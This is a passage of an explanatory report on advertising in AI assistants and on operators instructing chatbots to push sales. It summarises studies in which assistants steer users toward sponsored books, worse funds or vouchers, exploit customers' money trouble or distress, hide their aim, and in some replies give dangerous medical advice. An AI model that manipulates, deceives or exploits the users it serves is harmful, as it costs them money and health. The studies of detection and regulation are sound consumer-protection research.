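A subscription at least makes the user the company's customer, but most people don't pay for AI assistants. Proton, which sells a rival service, wrote that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users were paying at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now sells advertising as well as subscriptions, business services and access for software developers.

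OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August they were earning a billion dollars a year, at an annual rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October there were more than 100,000 advertisers and the advertisements ran in 89 countries. A billion dollars a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, while an American subscriber to the Plus plan pays 240 dollars a year. So OpenAI would lose a lot if advertising put people off subscribing, which supports the argument from reputation for now. The argument will weaken if advertising starts to bring in much more per user.

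OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists the data used to choose the advertisements that appear below answers on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. The system always uses the current conversation and basic details such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories of the user, and which advertisements she has hidden or clicked. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, notes that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. OpenAI doesn't offer it yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Its European privacy policy bases personalised advertisements on consent (Cornelißen 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*), so users there would have to opt in, while users elsewhere have to find the switch and turn it off.

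OpenAI said in its launch statement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By October, its help page listed both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors in choosing ads. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid per click or place bids aimed at an outcome, such as a sale. This is close to the system Varian described for search engines.

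The company promises several safeguards:

- Advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. They run on separate systems, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them visually apart.
- Advertisers don't see anyone's chats or memories, and receive only totals such as views and clicks. If a user writes to an advertiser through its advertisement, the advertiser sees those messages.
- ChatGPT shows no advertisements near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, in temporary chats, or to accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18.
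- Users can turn off personalisation, delete the data used for advertising, and ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement.
- Users on the Free plan can turn advertisements off altogether, in exchange for fewer messages and fewer features.

The first promise matters most for guidance. If OpenAI keeps it, Carol can ask how to spend less on food and get an answer that no grocer has paid for. Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify that OpenAI is keeping it. Even if the advertising system is separate, it may still have a lot of information about her. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model processes the conversation and suggests advertisements to go with it.

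So the answer may serve Carol's goal while the advertisement below it serves someone else's. OpenAI gives the example of a user who looks up recipes and sees advertisements for meal kits or grocery delivery. These may suit a busy cook, but a person trying to save money would often do better to ignore them. Debt and saving aren't among the sensitive topics the help page names, and financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria.

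Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises an October test by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can also upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that it usually deletes the list within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that they can target a list only if at least 25,000 users match. The minimum prevents advertisers from targeting one person, but a large lender could easily have 25,000 customers who missed a payment.

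In September OpenAI began testing what it calls Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. If Carol clicked one, she could go directly from an assistant whose answers advertisers are not supposed to influence to one sponsored by a seller.

OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That suggests users don't mind the advertisements, but it doesn't show whether they bought the right things, because a customer can trust the seller of a glossy product that was wrong for them. The August announcement mentions an online shop that made three times what it spent on advertising, but gives no comparable figure for whether users got what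 they came for.

### Meta and the other assistants

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told users that from 16 December 2025 it would use their interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements on its platforms (Meta, 2025). It said that they could still adjust what they saw with tools such as Ads Preferences. By Zoltan's account, Meta AI shows no advertisements in the chat itself, and Meta leaves out topics that it lists as sensitive. Meta doesn't use AI interactions this way in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, Zoltan found no setting that stops Meta from using a person's chats for advertising.

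Besides what the user types, the policy covers the assistant's replies, the actions people ask it to take, and information that other people give it about the user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reports that Meta also planned to personalise the assistant's answers using what people do on other businesses' sites and apps. Users can turn this off, but Meta will still collect the data.

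If Carol asks ChatGPT about a cheap holiday, any advertisement that follows is labelled and appears below the answer. If she asks Meta AI, she may see a travel advertisement on Instagram days later, with nothing to remind her of the conversation. It would then be harder for her to work out what information the company had used, or to object.

Zoltan checked the other services against the companies' help and news pages on 6 December 2026.

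| Service | Advertisements | What can feed them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat, and with personalisation also past chats, memories and other Microsoft data |
| Google's AI answers in Search | Yes, in some countries | The search, and with personalisation also the user's Google advertising profile |
| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Alexa+ | Yes, including sponsored products | The user's activity on Amazon |
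| Google's Gemini app | None yet, but a job advertisement sought someone to introduce them | Google doesn't use these chats for advertising by default |
| Grok | Announced in August 2025, no launch found | – |
| Perplexity | None, after ending them in late 2025 | – |
| Claude | None, after a pledge in February 2026 to stay free of advertising | – |

Some companies that charge users also earn money from advertisers. ChatGPT's Go plan costs 8 dollars a month in the United States and still carries advertisements. Meta has begun selling AI subscriptions, according to *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026), but remains largely an advertising business. A company that earns money only from subscriptions has no advertisers to please, but it is still paid whether or not its users reach their goals, just as Carol's payday assistant collects its 5 pounds whether or not she saves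 anything.

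## AI assistants that serve a seller's goal

Suppose Carol's bank has a chat assistant. She asks it whether to pay for a new washing machine from her savings or with a loan, and mentions that money has been tight since her employer cut her hours. The reply depends on her message and on the system prompt, a text she can't see that contains the bank's standing instructions. Most of it is probably harmless, such as the bank's name, its interest rates and a reminder to be polite. But the bank could add one sentence telling the assistant to get customers to take the loan.

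The business that deploys an assistant and writes these instructions is called its operator. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train models to rank an operator's instructions above a user's. This protects a shop whose customers try to talk its assistant into giving them a free television. It also means that the assistant may well pursue the bank's aim if it conflicts with Carol's goal.

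Carol's remark about her hours suggests that a small monthly payment would appeal to her, so the bank can tailor its pitch to her without a stored profile and without anyone there reading the conversation. She can ignore ChatGPT's advertisements because they appear below the answer, but the bank's sales pitch would be the answer itself.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much such an instruction changes what people choose. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Whenever an assistant searched the catalogue, it got the five closest matches to the reader's request, and the software randomly made one of them "sponsored".

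Each of the five conditions had about 400 participants. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. A second talked to an assistant that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups talked to an assistant instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For another, the assistant was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

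| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading assistant | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuading assistant with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading assistant that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

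People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. Replacing it with a neutral chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, compared with the neutral chatbot. Each chat participant got one of five models (Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5), and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between the models.

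The persuading assistants praised the sponsored books, connected them to what the reader had said, and wrote on average 67 words more about them than about the others. They rarely made outright false claims. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade, because the models chose their tactics as each conversation went on. But it suggests that the bank's assistant could promote the loan without exaggerating its merits, just by dwelling on the risk of running down her savings.

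After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Only 22.3 percent of people with the ordinary persuading assistant reported any bias. Those who did usually named a sponsored product, so the difficulty was in suspecting the assistant at all.

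### What it means to keep the book

Each participant could then keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, depending on the condition, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with a chatbot would have taken the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, most of those who had kept their book did so again.

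This is weaker support for the assistants than it seems. People who had been persuaded were about as keen on their books as everyone else, but no group was very keen. In every condition, well over half the participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

The 5-point drop is also large relative to the number of people who had a sponsored book. Suppose 35 out of 100 people with the persuading assistant kept their book, and 61 percent of those books, or about 21, were sponsored. If the five people who changed their minds were all among these 21, nearly a quarter of the group gave up their book after learning why the assistant had recommended it.

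The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the promoted books were no worse on average than the others. All five books on each list closely matched what the reader had asked for. The experiment shows that an assistant can redirect a choice, but not that it can sell people something bad. A reader steered from one good crime novel to another may have lost nothing, and the main loser would be the author whose publisher hadn't paid. In a real shop, sponsorship wouldn't be random, because the sellers with the most to gain from each sale could pay the most for it, and some of them would be selling overpriced products.

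Parmer's grocer also had satisfied customers, because he relied on them being content with the first good-enough snack. A reader who keeps her book may be content in the same way. People who used the chatbots rated the experience higher than people who used the search page did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

### When the promoted product is worse

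To find out whether an assistant can talk people into a bad choice, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built one from two imaginary index funds that followed the same market. Each fund charged a fixed fee on every payment and took a percentage of the total at the end, so that

final value = (payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth

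Market growth is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends on how much the investor pays in, whatever the market does. Suppose fund A charges 1 pound plus 6 percent of the rest, while fund B charges 4 pounds plus 1.5 percent of the rest. Before growth, a payment of 200 pounds is worth 199 × 0.94 = 187.06 pounds in fund A and 196 × 0.985 = 193.06 pounds in fund B. A payment of 40 pounds is worth more in fund A, at 36.66 pounds compared with 35.46 in fund B. Few people would see this at a glance, so an adviser is useful here.

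The adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which promoted a fund chosen at random. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people with no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, that share was 29.3 points lower. The chatbot was just as influential in another version, where participants learned that it belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice. In that version, another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the person being advised took the promoted fund.

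Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary people a commission to recommend one fund or the other. Their recommendations moved choices in the same directions, but by less. The bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Participants who said they worked as financial advisers were somewhat more persuasive than the amateurs, but less persuasive than the chatbot.

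Defenders of guidance can cite the first of these results. The honest chatbot helped people with a calculation that many of them would otherwise have got wrong, and a bank could offer one to every customer at very little cost. The dishonest chatbot ran on the same model and differed only in which fund its instructions named. The experiment therefore supports both the hope and the worry about AI advice, because the bank chooses whether its chatbot helps or misleads customers.

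In an earlier experiment, described in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial and emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that were excessive or likely to make the buyer dependent on them, and the harmful emotional options included unhealthy ways of coping, such as self-blame. People rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers worked for the user's benefit. Others had a hidden aim, and some of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

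In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time after talking to an adviser with a hidden aim, compared with 28 or 36 percent (the paper gives both figures) after talking to the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, they switched about 42 percent of the time with the hidden-aim adviser and about 13 percent with the neutral one. The list of tactics did not reliably change how often people switched, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to write its instructions. Jiang and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, a hidden aim raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

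Most participants still found the manipulative advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8 percent found the adviser that had only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. Nothing was at stake in these decisions, which may have made people more willing to follow bad advice. But Sabour and colleagues also screened out anyone whose health might make the experience distressing, and those people might have been easier to influence.

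### A voucher instead of a refund

These experiments all measured what people chose, whereas Jiang and colleagues studied what the assistants wrote, particularly whether they would use a customer's troubles against her. In their main example, an airline customer can have a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and says that money is extremely tight. Without a sales instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it mentioned how tight things were and continued, "I'd strongly suggest taking the $150 travel voucher". The assistant gave her lack of money as the reason to follow advice that would lose her $270.

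The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions of this kind, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, insurance, housing and travel. They first asked each of 15 models which of two options it would recommend, and dropped any decision on which the model had no clear view. They then set the other option as the operator's aim, so a model that switched its recommendation very probably did so because of the instruction. The model's first recommendation isn't always the best one for the customer, although in the voucher example it almost certainly is.

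Each customer's message also contained one sentence about her situation. She might say that she was too anxious to think straight, short of money, ignorant of the subject, or without anyone to talk to. A matching message said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative if it used her situation as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option, decide at once or stop asking other people. Sympathy didn't count. To see whether the instruction made assistants target people in difficulty, they calculated

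targeting = rise in exploitation for customers in difficulty − rise for customers who said the opposite

If the instruction raised exploitation by 18 percentage points for customers short of money and by 8 points for customers with plenty of it, the targeting score would be the difference, 10 points. A model that used the same hard sell on everyone would score zero.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's aim, and 12 of them used users' distress or money trouble to support it. The nine openly available models promoted the operator's option in 13.9 percent of replies without an instruction, 54.1 percent with one, and 69.3 percent when the instruction also offered the assistant points for succeeding. Three of Google's Gemini models complied in 86.5 to 91.4 percent of replies. Targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble in the openly available models, compared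 with 19.4 and 21.6 in the newest Gemini model.

Having nobody to talk to made no difference to how much the assistants exploited a customer. They exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did, perhaps because people who claim to know a lot are easy to flatter.

Some of the replies would be dangerous to follow. One told an anxious person with a head injury to sleep it off at home. Another encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop his antibiotics on the fourth day of a ten-day course. When the instructions described the aim as company policy, some assistants used the policy as an argument. One discouraged a patient from getting a second opinion before spinal surgery, saying that the medical and legal teams fully backed the plan.

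OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly complied. It promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instruction, compared with 1.4 percent without one. The smaller and older GPT-5.4-mini followed the instruction in 31.3 percent of replies, but it was less likely to exploit customers who had money trouble. It advised one person who was short of money not to pay 120 dollars for seats on a short flight, although it had been told to sell them. GPT-4.1-mini, which is older still, behaved like most of the other models. Developers can evidently build assistants that refuse such instructions, but a bank that wanted a compliant assistant could choose another model, since the newest Gemini in the test was among the most willing.

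The study covers single replies to invented customers, and real conversations are longer and messier. Two AI models labelled the replies. They agreed less often about exploitation than about whether a reply promoted the option, but their joint verdicts matched those of two human checkers in 96 percent of the cases where the humans agreed. Most importantly, nobody knows how many real customers would have taken the voucher. *Evaluating language models for harmful manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), a study with 10,101 participants that Jiang and colleagues cite, found that how readily a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. The Gemini models' scores therefore don't show that these models would sell the most vouchers.

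### Labels that mark the product

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is to label it. In the book experiment, sponsored choices were 55.5 percent with a warning and labels, compared with 61.2 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also took part in separate rounds a few weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison. Participants who saw labels were better at naming the promoted books, but almost two-thirds of the answers would still have been wrong or missing. The assistant's arguments were the same with labels, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

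Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had found something similar with a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. It inferred each user's interests, personality and circumstances from the conversation, then chose what to promote from a list of 6,556 products, brands and organisations. The researchers divided 179 people among a chatbot without advertising, one with unlabelled advertising and one with labelled advertising. In the labelled group, 49 percent noticed no advertisements. Some people saw the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Very few clicked on the label to find out more. Several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead, which is natural in a conversation, but the answer then comes from the system that is placing the advertisements and may conceal them.

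People rated the answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than the answers without advertising. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. Tang and Shin conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The Fast Company Middle East version of their article adds that the advertising made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, and that some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. Users' ratings would not have alerted the company to this loss of quality or given it a reason to correct the problem.

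Carol can learn from a label that somebody paid for a product's placement, but the label doesn't help her judge the argument she has just read. If the assistant says that emptying her savings account is risky, she needs to know whether it would say the same if it worked for a bank that earned nothing from loans. Participants in Greubel and colleagues' study knew that the bank had a stake in its chatbot's recommendations. Because the chatbot sometimes did recommend the better fund, they still couldn't tell whether it was doing so.

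### Explaining the sales pitch as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried a more detailed notice. Their interface interrupts the conversation with a warning that the chatbot may be manipulative. It then tags messages that contain manipulative tactics, highlights the wording, and explains what each tactic does and which hidden interest it may serve. The user can also open a summary of the whole conversation. In an early trial with 12 people, participants liked the tags but found a fuller panel overwhelming and mostly ignored it, so the researchers removed the panel.

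They then had 488 people ask for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. They thought explanations might work better than bare warnings had in earlier research. People with the interface moved 78 percent less toward the assistant's aim than people without it, and considered the assistant less reliable and its advice more biased.

This is a much better result than the labels produced, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Smith and colleagues measured beliefs, while Salvi and colleagues measured choices. A person can doubt an adviser and still buy the product. Every assistant in the interface experiment was also manipulative. A warning that makes people distrust a bad adviser may make them distrust a good one too, and Carol would lose by ignoring a chatbot that had correctly identified the cheaper fund.

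It also isn't clear which part of the interface helped, because the experiment compared all of it with none of it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the tags on individual tactics accounted for most of the benefit. In that study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conversations had a hidden aim, such as selling investments or paid mental health tools. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulative language didn't track how much people's beliefs changed. If the tactics in a message don't predict its effect, pointing them out may matter less than telling the user what the assistant is trying to achieve.

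For Carol, that would mean a notice such as "This assistant has instructions to recommend our loans". The bank knows about these instructions and could disclose them in one line, while an independent browser extension would have to infer them from the conversation.

### Detecting it from outside

Jiang and colleagues tested how well an outsider, such as a consumer organisation that collects customers' conversations without access to the bank's instructions, could detect exploitative sales talk. They trained small language models on labelled replies to distinguish it from ordinary sales talk. The best model averaged 79 percent accuracy using the reply alone and 83 percent using the customer's message as well, compared with 50 percent for guessing. General-purpose models without special training reached at most 62 percent. The trained detectors also worked on replies from GPT and Gemini models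 that were not in their training data, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from it.

They made more mistakes on replies to people in difficulty. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words. For example, "I know money is tight" can introduce either good advice or an offer of a bad loan.

A detector that is around 80 percent accurate can still raise mostly false alarms if exploitation is rare. In one test, 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative. A detector caught 67 percent of those, and 65 percent of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In a thousand replies, that is about 61 correct alarms and 32 false ones. If only 1 percent of a bank's replies were exploitative, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise about 7 correct alarms and 35 false ones per thousand replies. *Unknown Unknowns*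 (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found the same problem in detectors tested on ten kinds of hidden intention in AI models, including commercial ones. The detectors either raised more alarms than people could check or missed rare cases that mattered.

Proving that the operator is responsible is harder still. Assistants sometimes push an option without being told to, so a bad reply doesn't show that the bank asked for it. The detectors could usually distinguish instructed replies from uninstructed ones when the operator's aim was open. When the assistant was told to hide that aim, they did little better than guessing, and two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training the detectors on examples of concealment helped considerably, though less when the assistant used a kind of concealment that was not in the training examples.

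Hiding the seller's aim makes the assistant less effective at serving it. In the book experiment, concealment reduced the share of sponsored choices from 61.2 to 40.7 percent, because the assistant could no longer use some of its more obvious methods. In Jiang and colleagues' study, it cut the rate at which the openly available models promoted the operator's option from 54.1 to 26.2 percent. But 40.7 percent is still about twice the rate expected by chance, and a company that feared bad publicity might accept the lower figure.

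### What assistants do without a sales instruction

The assistants discussed so far were instructed to sell. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that an assistant without such instructions behaves more like an adviser to the buyer. Tannenbaum examined 279 first replies to requests for help with a choice or purchase, taken from a collection of older conversations with GPT models. About 23 percent contained a recommending phrase, and none contained a phrase that moved toward a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Of the 56 replies to people who clearly wanted to buy something, 24 contained a recommendation, 32 contained a caveat, and none moved toward a sale.

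Newer models did so occasionally. When the question used a word such as "buy" or "order", 9.5 percent of GPT-5.4's answers contained such a phrase. In a very small test with five invented products, GPT-5 nano proposed a next step every time when instructed to act as a sales representative, but only two times out of five as a general assistant. In both roles, it clearly picked the right product three times out of five.

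Tannenbaum considers this reluctance appropriate in an assistant meant to help buyers. The study is weak evidence, though. It counts phrases and doesn't measure sales, and the persuading assistants in the book experiment could change people's minds without saying "add to cart". Tannenbaum also works for a company that advises brands on AI, and the paper points readers toward Javo, a commercial sales agent. The older conversations end in July 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertising.

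Better-controlled studies support the general idea. Without an instruction to persuade, the assistants in the book experiment described sponsored and other books in almost the same language, even though the sponsored ones came first. When the operator had no aim, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini each recommended the option they had originally rejected in at most 2 percent of replies. GPT-5.2 could sell books well once Salvi and colleagues told it to, so Tannenbaum is describing a default role that an operator can change.

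There is far less evidence about what operators have told their assistants to do. Srivastav and colleagues mention reports that mental health apps had instructions to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. That closely resembles the arrangement in these experiments, but it is a second-hand account of a few products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that they are seeing paid placements in its answers. OpenAI denies that advertisers influence the answers. The speculation shows that these users don't entirely trust the company, but it isn't evidence of paid placement, since a product could appear in an answer because many people have written about it.

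More than 10,000 websites use chatbots supplied by other companies, many for customer service, according to research that Jiang and colleagues cite. None of these studies shows how many of those chatbots have a sales aim in their instructions. Such an aim wouldn't always be deceptive. Someone who asks a car dealer's chatbot about cars expects it to favor the dealer's own, as a salesman would. Carol has less reason to expect this from a budgeting app she set up to help her save, or from a bank that calls its chatbot an adviser.

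An outside researcher could still test the bank's assistant without seeing its instructions. She could ask it about the washing machine a few hundred times, sometimes saying that money was tight and sometimes that it wasn't, and count how often it recommended the loan. If she knew which model the assistant used, she could then put the same questions to that model without the bank's instructions. If only the bank's version urged loans on people who were short of money, that would suggest the bank's instructions were responsible.

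## Rules meant to keep companies on the user's side

If the researcher's test showed that the bank's instructions were to blame, someone would still have to make the bank change them. Legislators can ban certain kinds of influence, require a company to be loyal to the people whose data it holds, or change who pays for advice so that the company gains less by slanting it. Most laws now in force on digital manipulation are bans, and the newest mainly protect children.

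### What the AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that influence people below the level of awareness or use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting her behaviour. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Regulators can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

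Because Article 5(1)(b) includes the word "effect", it doesn't excuse a company whose software learned by trial and error which messages work, even if the company never found out why they did. Some philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional, which would excuse such a company.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission published draft guidelines two days later, and the final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the draft as neither binding nor authoritative, and courts will make the final decision on how much harm is significant.

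In the airline case, the assistant recommended a $150 voucher over a $420 refund to a customer who had said that money was extremely tight. If she lived in the EU, a regulator applying Article 5(1)(b) would have to answer four questions.

1. Is her money trouble the right kind of vulnerability? The Act's introductory notes mention people in extreme poverty, and the guidelines allow for temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. Someone who is just waiting for payday probably doesn't qualify.
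2. Did the assistant exploit it? It did, because it gave her lack of money as the reason to take the voucher. If it had pushed the voucher on everyone in the same words, this would be much harder to show.
3. Did it distort her behaviour, or aim to? The airline had told the assistant to promote the voucher, which the model never recommended without that instruction. This is good evidence of an aim. To prove an effect, the regulator would have to know what similar customers choose when nobody pushes them.
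4. Is significant harm likely? She would lose 270 dollars. That could be serious if she needed it for rent, but a regulator might well hesitate to call it significant. If 100,000 customers took the voucher, they would lose 27 million dollars between them, but Article 5(1)(b) refers only to harm to a person, while Article 5(1)(a) also mentions groups.

So the rules probably wouldn't stop the airline in most cases. A bank would run a greater legal risk if its assistant used the same argument to sell an expensive loan to someone already behind on her rent. The guidelines give a similar example of software that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

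Legislators set the threshold high partly to keep ordinary advertising out of the Act. As a result, the threshold is badly suited to regulating guidance that does each user a little harm, although the introductory notes allow regulators to count harm that builds up over time.

Older consumer law may help the airline customer more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids aggressive selling. One sign of aggressive selling is that the trader knows of a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement and exploits it. The pressure must significantly limit her freedom of choice and be likely to change her decision, but it need not cause significant harm. The airline could reply that it knew nothing about her misfortune, because only its software had read her message.

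### Screens, feeds and off switches

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick, which users took to mean that X had verified the account.

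The Act also bars platforms from using profiling to advertise to children, and from using sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions to target ads at anyone. Debt and low income don't count as sensitive data, so a lender can still target people who are short of money.

The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam over how it had done this. Facebook and Instagram users could choose such a feed, but the apps kept switching them back to the profiled one. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to preserve their choice. Milli and colleagues' Twitter study suggests that users may lose little by choosing such a feed.

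Article 25 doesn't cover a bank's own app because the app isn't an online platform. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to close this gap. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

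Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to deceive or manipulate consumers through an online interface. A blacklist would ban ten specific tricks outright, such as fake notifications and repeated requests to reverse a decision, and the Commission could add more without a new law. The ban would clearly cover a bank that hid the "no" button, but it might not cover an assistant that argues for a loan in an ordinary chat window, because a regulator would have to treat the assistant's arguments as part of the interface.

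The proposal does less to stop companies from exploiting users' weak moments. When the Commission consulted the public in 2025, its list of concerns included targeted advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The impact assessment's preferred option included a ban on such advertising. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal bans only profiling that uses sensitive data or targets people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors.

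A regulator could still use the proposal's general rules against a lender that targets people in difficulty. Article 5(3) would extend the definition of a vulnerable consumer to anyone in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the regulator would have to show that the circumstance was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points out that financial pressure, tiredness or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch. Many people affected in these ways would not meet the Article 5(3) test.

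Companies would have to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring companies to leave these features off until users turned them on, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers. In its consultation, 58 percent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that relying on an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. Her objection fits what Allcott and colleagues found about screen-time tools, which most phones have and few people use.

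Other parts of the proposal would help people who keep paying for services they no longer use. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies would have to send reminders before renewing a subscription and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively agreed. These rules would reduce the profit companies make from inactive subscribers without anyone having to prove manipulation.

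The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. In March, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had asked the Commission to pause the project and enforce existing laws better. The association cited the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which had found that the evidence for the proposal was not robust enough. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but supports new rules because regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case and the practices have spread anyway.

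### American cases against slanted advice

The main American consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has held since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A loss of 270 dollars for each of 100,000 customers would meet that standard. Other agencies police airlines and banks.

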